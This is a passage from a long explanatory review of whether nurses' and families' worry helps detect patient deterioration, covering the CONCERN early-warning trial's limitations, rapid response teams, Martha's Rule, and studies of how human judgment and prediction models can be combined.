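Patients also went home sooner, though by less than the researchers first reported. The researchers issued a correction in 2026. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected ratio for length of stay as 0.96 (interval 0.93 to 0.99), compared with 0.91 originally. On an average stay of just over seven days, a 4% reduction is about seven hours. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* page still gives a figure of 11.2%, which was too high even before the correction, since a ratio of 0.91 means a stay about 9%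 shorter. Yin and colleagues cite the correction and still describe the risk of death as lower with the score.

### Which deaths the trial counted

A fall of about a third in deaths is a remarkable result for a coloured icon that nobody had to click on, but it doesn't include every death. The researchers counted each stay only once, under whatever happened first. The four events in the table and the patients who went home without any of them add up exactly to the total in each group. A patient who developed sepsis and died of it a week later therefore counts under sepsis. The 0.55% and 0.95% cover only patients who died without an earlier sepsis, cardiac arrest or unplanned transfer, so the gap in total deaths could be larger or smaller.

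This matters because transfers to intensive care went up. A patient who would die whatever the staff did counts as a death if she dies on the ward, but as a transfer if a red icon prompts the team to move her to intensive care and she dies there. Dividing the counts by the adjusted hazard ratios suggests that, with the score, there were roughly 100 fewer deaths than expected and 100 more transfers. If all of those extra transferred patients went on to die, the score changed which event came first without preventing any deaths.

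That extreme case is very unlikely, since most patients who move to intensive care survive. Columbia University also lists a later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unplanned transfer from an ordinary ward, in which patients from wards with the score died less often than those from the other wards. This is some evidence against mere relabelling, but it is not decisive, because if the score led doctors to transfer people who were less ill, the death rate among transferred patients would fall even if no individual patient did better. A count of every death in each group, whatever came before it, would do much to settle the matter.

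The exclusions raise a similar problem. The researchers dropped patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the trial's outcomes occurred. A red icon might lead a doctor to talk to a dying patient's family a day earlier, and if the family then agreed to an order, that patient's death would not be counted. There is no sign that this happened, but many hospital deaths follow such orders, so even a small shift in their timing could affect a comparison of 181 deaths with 265.

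### Patients who changed units

Patients moved between units that showed the score and units that didn't. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so someone who spent four days on a ward with the score and died on their first day in a unit without it would count as a usual-care death. Such mixing usually makes two groups look more alike, which would mean that the true effect was larger than the measured one. But it could exaggerate the effect if the sickest patients tended to end up in usual-care units, which included 12 of the 21 intensive care units. The adjustment for time in intensive care should correct for much of this.

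The usual-care patients also had somewhat more chronic illness. Adjustment hardly changed the result for deaths, but it moved the hazard ratio for sepsis from 0.82 to 0.93, which removed more than half of the apparent benefit. Other differences may remain. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals often grouped infected patients on particular wards, and the researchers did not adjust for COVID.

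*The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the trial's protocol, describes a time-series design, and according to Rossetti's supplement, the researchers originally planned to include six months of data from before the score appeared. They dropped both the unit-by-unit analysis and the earlier data because so many patients moved between units. Those months could have shown whether the units that received the score already had fewer deaths.

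### Was it the worry?

Even if the whole effect is real, the trial doesn't show that nurses' worry produced it. The trial compared units that displayed the score with units that didn't, and the first group also got training sessions, posters, pocket cards and local champions. A score based on vital signs, shown in the same list with the same training, might have saved as many lives or none. Researchers would need a third group of units using that score to find out. They might add a fourth in which nurses simply press a button when they are worried, to test whether inferring worry from charting habits is necessary.

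Other trials give little reason to expect that just any displayed score would do as well as CONCERN. Yin and colleagues pooled six randomized trials of surveillance technology outside intensive care and found no clear effect on deaths. For systems based on predictive models, the odds ratio was 1.22, with an interval from 0.61 to 2.31. They left the CONCERN trial out of this comparison because it included both ordinary wards and intensive care. The six trials had only 13,716 observations, less than a quarter of CONCERN's, and the interval is wide enough to include both a large benefit and serious harm. CONCERN may be better than those systems, or its trial may have produced an unusually favourable result in a field with few large trials.

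The developers say the score helps by giving the team more time. They report that it can identify risk up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems, though that is the best case. In a later analysis of 54 patients whose score had risen before an unplanned transfer and who then developed sepsis, each hour between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death. It is plausible that longer delays raise the risk of death, but not by this much, since a ten-hour delay would multiply the odds by about 12. The small sample probably accounts for much of the estimate's size.

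Another later analysis, listed by Columbia University, found a larger reduction in the risk of death among patients whose first language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.42. Patients who can't easily tell a doctor they feel worse may have the most to gain from a signal that doesn't depend on their saying so. But this is one subgroup, examined after the trial, and the result needs to be confirmed in a second trial.

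### Criticism and replication

Most published commentary on the trial has been enthusiastic, with some practical warnings. Peter Liu, reviewing it for the newsletter JournalFeed, advised hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting such a system. His advice fits the trial's figures, because a hospital with no free beds could not have made the extra transfers. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, pointed out that charting varies between units and between nurses. Nurses may enter readings later as a shift gets busier, so the score could be slowest on the wards where patients are sickest.

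Gleason also noted that the extra charting doesn't always start with the nurse. A relative may run into the corridor to say that something is wrong, or an assistant may decide to take another set of readings. CONCERN can therefore detect a family's worry, provided that a nurse responds by doing something that is recorded in the chart.

No second randomized trial has yet repeated the result. Researchers have tested the prediction method on the 208-hospital database mentioned earlier. Columbia University calls that an independent validation, but two of CONCERN's developers, Sarah Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, co-wrote the paper. The study tested whether charting patterns predict deterioration, not whether showing a score prevents deaths. Another study, across five health systems and funded until January 2027, is observational. Rossetti also discloses that she is an inventor on a patent application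 for the technology, which is another reason to want a trial run by someone else.

For a test at a rural hospital, Columbia University's page reports 97% agreement between the score and expert chart review "across 265 patients". Rossetti's slides show that the reviewers examined only 37 cases and agreed with the score in 36. They examined five of the 128 patients who had stayed green throughout, which is far too few to show how often the score misses a patient who is getting worse.

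### Letting worry summon the team

A rapid response team is a group of clinicians, usually with intensive care skills, who come to a patient on an ordinary ward when the staff call. At the Albert Einstein hospital in São Paulo, Brazil, the criteria for calling include an oxygen level of 90% or less, a breathing rate below 8 or above 28, a systolic blood pressure below 90 or above 180, a heart rate below 40 or above 130, and a change in consciousness. The last criterion is the nurse's worry, which is enough by itself to justify a call. An intensive care specialist should then reach the bedside within five minutes.

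In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) examined 4,634 rapid response calls over two years. Nurses made 27% of the calls because of worry alone and another 39% because of worry together with an abnormal vital sign, so a rule based only on measurements would have missed more than a quarter of the calls.

| Reason for the call | Calls | Moved to intensive care | Had laboratory tests |
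|---|---|---|---|
| Worry alone | 1,263 | 40% | 55% |
| Worry and abnormal vital signs | 1,797 | 37% | 59% |
| Abnormal vital signs alone | 1,574 | 50% | 43% |

Two in five calls made on worry alone ended with a transfer to intensive care, a far higher share than at the Mayo Clinic, where nurses recorded every worry, including those they didn't call about. The doctors who came also ordered medication for about three quarters of the patients in every group.

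Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses call earlier, so the team can treat more patients on the ward. A simpler explanation is that patients with normal vital signs are less ill, but that doesn't fit the middle row of the table, where patients also had abnormal vital signs and yet went to intensive care least often. Perhaps worried nurses called sooner about these patients, or perhaps nurses gave only the measurement as the reason when a patient was so obviously ill that worry hardly needed mentioning. The study had no comparison group without a worry criterion, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

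In the MERIT trial, published in 2005, Ken Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned Australian hospitals to introduce medical emergency teams or carry on as before. Staff could call the team for any patient they were seriously worried about, as well as for abnormal measurements. They called far more often in the hospitals with the new system, but the combined rate of cardiac arrest, unexpected death and unplanned admission to intensive care was not clearly lower. Yin and colleagues pooled MERIT with two later trials of similar systems and found an odds ratio of 0.94 for cardiac arrest or resuscitation (interval 0.77 to 1.14), which is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

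MERIT tested the whole package, so, like CONCERN, it did not test worry by itself. Its combined outcome also counts an unplanned admission to intensive care as a failure, though the patient may have needed it. When CONCERN's deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned transfers are also combined, they come to 2.4% of stays with the score and 2.8% without it. After a rough adjustment using the published hazard ratios, the relative difference shrinks to about 3%, which would make CONCERN's result look much like MERIT's. One interpretation is that MERIT's outcome could have hidden lives saved by timely transfers. Another, less favourable to CONCERN, is that some of the deaths it appeared to prevent happened after a transfer.

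### Giving families the same right

In England, Martha's Rule gives patients and families, as well as staff, the right to ask at any hour for an urgent review by a team other than the one in charge of the patient. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13. Her parents had told hospital staff that they were worried, and a coroner later found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Under the rule, staff also regularly ask patients or their families how the patient is doing, much as staff at Monash Health do.

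The separate team is the important part. Martha's parents did speak up, but they had no way to bypass the doctors who had already made up their minds. Asking the question more often would not have solved that if the answer had gone to the same doctors.

The health service counts how many people call and how many calls lead to a change of treatment. These counts can show that people use the service and that reviewers often find something to change, but not how many deaths the rule prevents, because the treating team might have made the same change a few hours later. Reviewers may also be more willing to change treatment when they know that a family is alarmed. A comparison with similar hospitals that had not yet introduced the rule would be more informative.

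### From the bedside to someone who can act

In all of these arrangements, a person at the bedside provides the signal and the hospital passes it to someone with the authority to act. None of them requires a machine to detect what the nurse or parent saw. They differ in how much they require of the worried person. A nurse who calls the rapid response team has to decide that the worry is worth another doctor's time, and a parent who uses Martha's Rule has to bypass the team treating their child. With CONCERN, the nurse needs no such courage and only has to keep checking the patient and charting the results.

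A doctor can also scroll past a red icon, whereas a rapid response call obliges someone to come. The caller can say what is wrong, but a doctor who sees the icon still has to find the nurse and ask what she noticed.

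## Dividing decisions when the person knows something the model does not

A nurse's worry and a model's low risk score can both be reasonable, because the nurse may have noticed something missing from the model's data. The hospital then has to decide which one should determine the patient's care. Statisticians and economists have developed methods to test whether, at least on average, a person's judgment adds anything to the data, and to compare ways of using what the person knows.

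### How a worse predictor can add information

Alur and colleagues use three variables to describe the problem. Y is the outcome, such as whether a patient deteriorates. X is everything the model receives. U is whatever else the person can perceive, which in a hospital is the unrecorded context. The person's prediction can depend on both X and U, but the model's can depend only on X.

Comparing a person's accuracy with a model's does not show whether the person has anything to add, because a person who predicts less accurately may still have useful information that the model lacks. A simplified version of an example from Alur and colleagues illustrates this. Suppose X is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, U is equally likely to be −1 or 1, and Y is their sum. The model sees only X and uses it as its prediction of Y, so it is always wrong by 1 and its average squared error is 1. The person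 sees both X and U, but predicts Y by adding 1 for each positive value and subtracting 1 for each negative one. This prediction is right when X is 1 or −1 but wrong by 2 when X is 3 or −3, so its average squared error is 2.

The person's error is twice the model's, but anyone with both X and the person's prediction can subtract the part that came from X, recover U, and predict Y perfectly. Similarly, Meehl's formulas could beat clinicians on average even if the clinicians had noticed some real "broken legs", meaning decisive facts that the formulas left out.

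### Swapping the doctors' decisions

U is not in the data, so researchers have to look for its effects. If a doctor's judgment adds nothing to X, then among patients with the same X it should be unrelated to the outcome. Alur and colleagues turn this into a test with four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded data are identical, or as close to identical as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the doctors' decisions about the two patients.
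3. Count the errors in the swapped data.
4. Repeat this many times, and see how often the swapped data contain as few errors as the real data.

Suppose two patients have identical records. The doctor admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping the two decisions would create two errors. If doctors were only guessing between such patients, swaps would remove errors as often as they created them. A swap doesn't change the number of errors if both patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

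The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with bleeding in the digestive tract. X was the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction of a bad outcome, and a decision to discharge as a prediction that there would be none. A bad outcome meant urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge.

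Only about 42% of patients had a bad outcome, but the doctors were cautious and admitted 86%. Their decisions were correct 55% of the time and caught 99% of the bad outcomes. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been correct 60% of the time and caught 98% of the bad outcomes.

But the doctors had used information that the score lacked. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions within a pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. None of the 1,000 reshuffled datasets had as few errors as the real one. No model limited to those nine inputs could have told the two patients in a pair apart.

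The doctors had a modest amount of extra information. If chance had decided which patient in each pair got which decision, the doctors would have made about 40 more errors among the 2,000 patients. This figure may understate what they knew, because doctors who admit nearly everyone rarely treat two similar patients differently.

The result also depends on which features count as X. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood-thinning drugs, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not among the score's nine inputs. A patient's prescription may be elsewhere in the record, or the doctor may learn of it only from the patient. The test treats it as U either way. It therefore shows that the doctors knew something the score did not include, but not that this information was missing from the hospital's record.

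### Patients a model cannot tell apart

The test is much harder to run on a model that reads the whole record, because almost no two patients have identical records. Even with nine inputs, 2,893 of the bleeding patients fell into 669 groups of identical cases, most with only a handful of patients. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a looser standard. It treats patients in a group as indistinguishable if no model of a chosen kind can predict their outcomes much better than by giving them all the same risk. If doctors' decisions still track outcomes within such a group, the doctors are contributing something that those models miss.

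The researchers chose simple decision trees with at most three questions in a row, which reduced the 669 groups to 7. Among 724 patients set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions were still informative within groups. But adding those decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. A three-question tree is also a weak model, so a stronger one might get some of the information the decisions provide from the nine inputs.

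A hospital can divide the work by choosing, for each of the seven groups, whether to admit everyone, discharge everyone, or leave the decision to the doctor, which makes 2,187 possible policies. One policy automates 86% of decisions and leaves doctors only the group where their judgment helped most. It would admit 53.6% of the patients who did not need admission, compared with 77.0% under the doctors. But it would catch only 97.4% of the bad outcomes, and under clinical guidelines, such rules should catch at least 99%.

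People can also add to a model's predictions when they have no extra information. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) compared radiologists with eight models at detecting collapsed lung tissue on 500 chest X-rays. All eight models flagged 148 of the X-rays as positive. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106.

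The paper describes the radiologists as outperforming the models on these patients, which is true by its correlation measure. But that radiologist got 107 answers right, and each model got 106. Other radiologists voted on the correct answers, so shared habits may also have counted as accuracy. More importantly, the radiologists had only the X-ray, so they must have found their information in data the models already had. A better model might find it too, which would be impossible if the information were missing from the model's input.

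### A thousand patients with the same score

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 patients the same 2% risk of deteriorating over the next day. Twenty of them deteriorate, so the model is right on average. Nurses are worried about 50 of the patients, including 8 of the 20 who deteriorate. The risk is 16% for patients nurses are worried about (8 of 50) and about 1.3% for the others (12 of 950).

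Some common measures would make the nurses look useless. If each worry counts as a prediction of deterioration, the nurses are right about 946 patients, fewer than the 980 someone would get right by predicting that nobody would deteriorate. Adding the worries to the model lowers its average squared error by only about 5%, from 0.0196 to 0.0186, which is close to the proportional change in the bleeding study. Averages like these mostly reflect the many patients about whom the nurses had little to add.

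If a nurse is worried about 50 of 1,000 patients, a doctor who reviews those 50 will see 8 who are about to deteriorate, compared with an average of one in a random sample of 50.

### Five arrangements

The value of the nurses' information depends on what the hospital lets them do with it. Suppose the hospital wants a doctor to review every patient whose risk is above 5%, which means it considers one missed deterioration as bad as 20 reviews. Suppose also that the model gives 100 patients a 20% risk, and 20 of them deteriorate. Nurses feel reassured about 40 of the 100, but 4 of those 40 deteriorate, so patients who reassure a nurse still have a 10% risk, which is above the hospital's threshold.

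The table assumes that nurses act on every worry and feeling of reassurance whenever the arrangement lets them. The total cost counts each review as 1 and each missed deterioration as 20, and leaves out the nurses' own time.

| Arrangement | Doctor's reviews | Deteriorations missed, out of 40 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 20 | 500 |
| Nurses' judgment as a model input | 150 | 12 | 390 |
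| Model hands 200 low-risk patients to nurses | About 110 | About 18 | About 480 |
| Nurses can override freely | 110 | 16 | 430 |
| Nurses can only escalate | 150 | 12 | 390 |

When nurses' judgment is an input, the model can weigh it against its other inputs. In the group of 1,000, a nurse's worry has a likelihood ratio of about 9, so it raises a 2% risk to 16%, which is high enough to justify a review. If worry were equally informative about a patient with a 0.2% risk, it would raise that risk to just under 2%, which is too low to justify one. The model needs records of many past patients to learn such weights, and the weights become inaccurate if nurses start reporting worry more readily.

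Computer scientists call letting a model hand cases to a person "learning to defer". *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) credits the idea to papers from 2018 and 2020 and gives the basic condition for it to help: the expected reduction in error must exceed the cost of consulting the expert. But the model has to choose the cases using X. It can't tell which of the 1,000 patients have a strange look in their eyes, so if the nurses have time to assess only 200, it can do no better than pick them arbitrarily. On average, the nurses will then be worried about 10 patients, and one or two of those will deteriorate. Handing over all 1,000 would find all 8, but the model would not be helping to direct the nurses' attention.

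Handing a case to an expert can also waste information that only the model has. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) construct a case with four possible answers. The correct one depends on two yes-or-no facts, one available only to the model (derived from the vital signs, say) and the other only to the expert (from the patient's spoken history). Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and is right half the time, so the expected accuracy is 50% however the cases are divided between them. A model that also receives the expert's fact is right every time.

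The example is an extreme case of a general problem. Pugnana and colleagues propose that the model request the expert's information instead of giving up the decision, and that it use a limited number of questions where they should help most. The model could then combine the two facts, but it would still have to use X to choose whom to ask about, so it would have no basis for choosing among the 1,000 patients. Asking on a schedule, as staff at Monash Health do with parents, avoids the need to choose.

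The person can also decide which cases to leave to the model. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) show in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* that the best model for this purpose may not be the one that performs best alone. In their example, people use a flight-booking assistant only for personal travel, so its designer should make it good at personal trips even if it gets worse at business ones. Similarly, if nurses take charge of the 50 patients who worry them and leave the other 950 to the model, it should estimate the risk for those 950 at 1.3% rather than 2%. Finding the best design is computationally hard in general, though Greenwood and colleagues give efficient methods for some simpler cases.

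### Should a nurse be able to cancel a review?

Free override and escalation-only override treat the 1,000 low-risk patients identically. They differ only when a nurse wants to cancel a review that the model has triggered. In the example, cancelling 40 reviews misses 4 deteriorations, which is a bad trade if each missed deterioration counts as much as 20 reviews. The nurses' reassurance halved the estimated risk to 10%, which was still high enough to justify a review.

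More informative reassurance would reverse this. In the Riga study of feverish children, a doctor's reassurance had a likelihood ratio of 8.8 for the absence of serious infection. If nurses' reassurance were as informative about deterioration, it would lower a 20% risk to about 3%, and cancelling the review would be right. But the lower end of the interval around the Riga figure was 2.2, which would lower the risk only to about 10%. A hospital that doesn't know how informative its nurses' reassurance is has good reason to let them add reviews but not cancel them.

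The drawback of escalation-only override is that it can only add work. In the example, finding the 8 extra patients is worth 160 reviews, so nurses who escalated 50 patients to find them would improve on the model alone, but nurses who escalated 300 would make things worse. The rule also stops nurses from correcting an obvious false alarm, such as a racing pulse reading caused by a loose sensor. A sensible compromise might let nurses cancel a review because of a fact that a colleague can check, but not because of a feeling.

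One of the policies for the bleeding patients resembles escalation-only override. It admits everyone in the highest-risk group, where the model's estimated risk is 90% or more, and leaves all other decisions to the doctors. Alur and colleagues found that this policy performed exactly as the doctors did, because the doctors had already admitted everyone in that group. The policy would have changed no decisions in these data, since it only prevents doctors from failing to admit highest-risk patients.

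### When the worry follows the score

The example so far assumes that nurses form their own view of each patient. If they instead see the score first and worry about anyone whose score is above 5%, they will worry about all 100 high-risk patients and none of the 1,000 others.

The nurses' worry adds no information for anyone who already has the score, because within each group they treat every patient alike. Overall, it still has a likelihood ratio of 6.6, since they are worried about 20 of the 40 patients who deteriorate and only 80 of the 1,060 who don't. Using it as an input would leave the model's predictions unchanged, and the nurses would never override the model. In each of these arrangements the total cost would return to 500, the same as for the model alone.

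A hospital could easily mistake this for success, because the nurses and the model would agree about every patient. To find out whether the nurses are adding anything, it would have to compare patients with the same score, as in the swapping test. It could also prevent some of the problem by recording the nurse's worry before displaying the score. This is harder on a ward than in an experiment, because a nurse assessing a patient in the afternoon may well remember the morning's score. If worry is one of the model's inputs, the afternoon nurse may also count an earlier nurse's worry twice, as a doctor can with a lactate order.

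### Choosing what to ask

A doctor can ask each patient different questions, whereas many models use a fixed list of inputs. *The Value of Context* (Iakovlev and Liang, 2024) analyses how much this flexibility is worth. In its setup, a human evaluator and an algorithm both have some standard facts about a person, such as symptoms and test results. The algorithm also receives a large, fixed share of the person's other characteristics. The human learns a smaller share, but these are the facts that would help that particular person most.

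They find that the expected benefit of choosing the facts shrinks towards zero as the number of characteristics grows. Suppose a patient has 100 yes-or-no characteristics and the doctor learns 10 of them. An enormous number of possible patients share those 10 answers, and the doctor's estimate is an average over all of them. Learning a different 10 characteristics would give an average over a different set of possible patients, but the two averages would usually be close. More characteristics mean more ways to choose the facts, but the averages converge faster than the number of choices grows.

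A patient who wants an accurate evaluation is better off with an algorithm that receives 90% of the characteristics than with a human who receives the most helpful 10%, once there are at least 14 characteristics. This assumes mild conditions on how much the patient values accuracy.

The conclusion depends on nobody knowing beforehand which of these characteristics matter, or in which direction. It can fail if only a few facts are relevant and the patient can mention them all. It can also fail if someone knows what a fact means. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient with a possible thyroid condition who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this raises the risk.

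Much of what people notice at the bedside resembles the Chernobyl example. A parent who reports that a baby has stopped laughing knows this is a bad sign. Iakovlev and Liang's result gives a reason to doubt that a free conversation will usually reveal more than a long, fixed list of questions. It does not show that a model with enough inputs can replace a nurse in the room, because they also leave out information that only the human can obtain.

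### Measuring what each party leaves unused

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure how much the best possible use of an extra piece of information could improve a decision. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each combination of signals precedes each outcome. They compare the best result this decision-maker could achieve from one party's decisions alone with the best result from both parties' decisions.

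In the invented hospital, the average risk across all 1,100 patients is 3.6%. Someone with no information about individual patients would therefore review nobody and miss 40 deteriorations, for a total loss of 800. The model's scores reduce the loss to 500, and adding the nurses' worry reduces it to 390. The model therefore accounts for 300 of the total reduction of 410, and the nurses' worry accounts for the other 110. The nurses' reassurance has no value by this measure, because it would not change which patients the doctor should review.

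Guo and colleagues used the method on data from an experiment in which people tried to identify deepfakes, videos faked with AI. A model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, while people's own judgments contained about 15%. When people could see the model's prediction before deciding, their decisions contained about 30%, less than half as much as the model's predictions alone. The total included only the human and AI judgments and seven hand-labelled features of each video, such as a flickering face, so the true total may be higher.

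The method showed that radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays contained information that five models had missed, and that the models contained information missing from the reports. This is better evidence than a comparison with other radiologists' opinions, because the outcome came from blood tests for heart strain and damage. But it doesn't show whether the radiologists' additional information came from the image or from something else they knew about the patient.

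In the same calculation, 12 of the 20 patients who deteriorate in the group of 1,000 have a low score and don't worry anyone, so no way of combining the model with the nurses can pick them out. Only a new source of information could.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a different limit, based on how often the person and the model make mistakes about the same cases. The more their errors overlap, the less a rule that combines their answers and confidence can gain. This is plausible, but the formula for how much overlap is too much applies only to judges who are barely better than chance. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a maximum correlation of 3.2, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The analysis also excludes conversations that produce new answers, so it doesn't cover a nurse telling the doctor what has changed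 about a patient.

Whether a person and a model achieve complementarity also depends on how errors are counted. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) defines it as the pair having a lower error than either alone. Complementarity is impossible for the 1,000 patients if the measure is the number of correct predictions. Even a patient with a 16% risk will probably not deteriorate, so predicting "no" for every patient gives the most correct answers possible, 980. But if errors are weighted by the hospital's own costs, adding the nurses' worry is clearly better than using the model alone.

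Ferrario and colleagues add that nobody can measure complementarity until the outcomes are known. A good record over past patients gives a nurse some reason to rely on the arrangement, but she can't tell from it whether tonight's patient is among the 8 who will deteriorate or the 42 who won't.

### Outcomes that the decision changes

All of these methods compare judgments with recorded outcomes, so like the cohort studies, they can mislead when acting on a worry changes the outcome. Suppose 8 of the 50 patients who worry a nurse would deteriorate without treatment, and doctors treat 6 of them in time to prevent it. The record then shows 2 deteriorations among the 50, a risk of 4% instead of 16%. If the doctors had prevented all 8, the record would show none, and a model trained on it would associate worry with safety and give lower risk scores to the patients who most needed a doctor.

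In the bleeding study, the bias may go the other way. An admission counted as correct if the patient had a bad outcome, and one of those outcomes was urgent treatment in hospital, which only admitted patients can have. If the doctor sent home a similar patient whose bleeding then stopped, the discharge also counted as correct, even if a specialist would have treated that patient in hospital. Alur and colleagues point out that a specialist other than the admitting doctor usually decided on the treatment, and that the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. These facts reduce the problem but don't remove it, and they acknowledge that their test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

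A hospital can partly avoid this by recording the patient's condition when the doctor arrives, before any treatment. If the doctor finds a patient in early sepsis, the nurse was right to worry, even if the patient goes home well three days later.

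## Experiments and field data on people who overrule models

The calculations for the invented hospital assume that nurses overrule the model when they know something it lacks, and otherwise accept its output. In practice, people may overrule a model without knowing anything extra, or defer to it despite having something to add. Researchers have studied this in experiments, where they can give participants a fact that the model lacks, and in courts, companies and public agencies, where they have to infer from the results whether a person knew anything extra.

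### A photograph the model never saw

Hemmer, Vössing and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Information Asymmetry in Human-AI Teams*, analysed the answers of 101 people, recruited online, who estimated the prices of 15 houses in California. A model predicted each price from the street, city, floor area and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. All the participants saw these facts, and 48 of them also saw a photograph of the house. They first made their own estimate, then saw the model's prediction with a range around it, and could then adjust that prediction. The researchers had told them that the model did not have the photographs.

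| Average error | Without the photograph | With the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Participants after seeing the prediction | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |

Participants with the photograph beat the model by about $15,000, or 9%. Those without it beat the model by about $3,000, which could be due to chance. So ordinary people can improve on a better predictor when they have a useful fact that it lacks.

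The photograph improved the estimates of people working alone by about $50,000, but those of people who also had the prediction by only $12,000. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a large house in an expensive street usually looks expensive, and the model already had data on the size and the street. The rest may be knowledge that participants had and failed to use. The conditions were about as favourable as they could be, since everyone in the group saw the same photograph and knew for certain that the model had not been given it. A nurse with a vague unease about a patient has neither advantage. The study used only 15 houses, so a different selection could have changed the size of the gain.

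### Averaging instead of correcting

People often waste private knowledge by averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and giving the algorithm the same weight every time, whether or not they know something it doesn't. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* calls this naïve advice weighting.

In an invented example, an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 units of each of two products. The manager, who tends to guess low, would have predicted 80 for both, but knows that a local festival will add 40 sales of the second product and so predicts 120 for it. Averaging the manager's predictions with the algorithm's gives 90 and 110. The best predictions are 100 and 140, which are the algorithm's figures plus the effect of the festival. Averaging lowers the first prediction for no reason and raises the second by only a quarter of the sales the festival will add.

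In an online experiment, participants who predicted demand for 20 products showed this habit, which raised their error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling people which facts the algorithm used, without explaining how it used them, reduced error by 25%. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which reduced error by 34%.

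Another approach, proposed in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, is to ask people how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that they have and it doesn't use. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions than asking for a complete forecast, because human judgments contain random error. A complete forecast includes the person's errors even on matters the algorithm already handles well.

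The same reasoning would apply on a ward. A nurse who is asked for a patient's overall risk has to weigh the patient's pulse and age again, probably less consistently than the model did. Asking instead what the chart leaves out, and how much it matters, limits the nurse's contribution to the missing information, but this works only if the nurse knows what information the model was given.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

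*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough medical experiment. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information, some with the patient's history, some with a model's predictions, and some with both. The history, which the model did not see, included the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers told the radiologists that the model had been trained only on X-rays.

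The researchers judged the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Medical records would have given the true answer for only some patients, because few chest conditions have a definitive test and hospitals mostly run such tests on patients whom a radiologist has already flagged.

Having the history brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the model's predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to the model's but did not significantly improve them on average, although the model alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Having the history did not make them noticeably better at using the predictions. An ideal combination of radiologist and model would have reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the model alone.

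The 4% may slightly overstate how much the history helped. The specialists had also read it, so a radiologist who saw the same notes would tend to agree with the specialists more often, even when the notes were misleading.

Gains and losses also cancelled out in the average. The predictions helped when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. They also did harm when the radiologist was already confident without them that nothing was wrong. An ideal reasoner can't do worse with more information, so the radiologists must have combined the predictions badly with their own judgment.

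Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined it with a formula for the odds:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the model's prediction) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner gives the model's prediction a weight (b) of 1 and their own judgment a weight (d) of 1. Automation bias, giving a machine's output too much weight relative to one's own judgment, means that b is larger than d. The radiologists had the opposite bias, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the model's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 8. The odds should rise to 2 to 1, a chance of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist ends up at about 34%.

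Underweighting the model's prediction would not by itself have made anyone worse off, since a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction is still better informed than before. The harm came from radiologists also treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how this can lead someone to change an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a model gives a middling score to 10% of the X-rays that show a condition and 5% of those that don't. Taken alone, a middling score doubles the odds of the condition. But among X-rays that a radiologist finds slightly suspicious, the model might give a middling score to 10% of those with the condition and 20% of those without it, because the features that look suspicious to the radiologist also raise the model's score. For these X-rays, a middling score halves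 the odds. A radiologist who estimated a 20% chance of the condition should lower it to 11%, but one who ignores the overlap will raise it to 33%.

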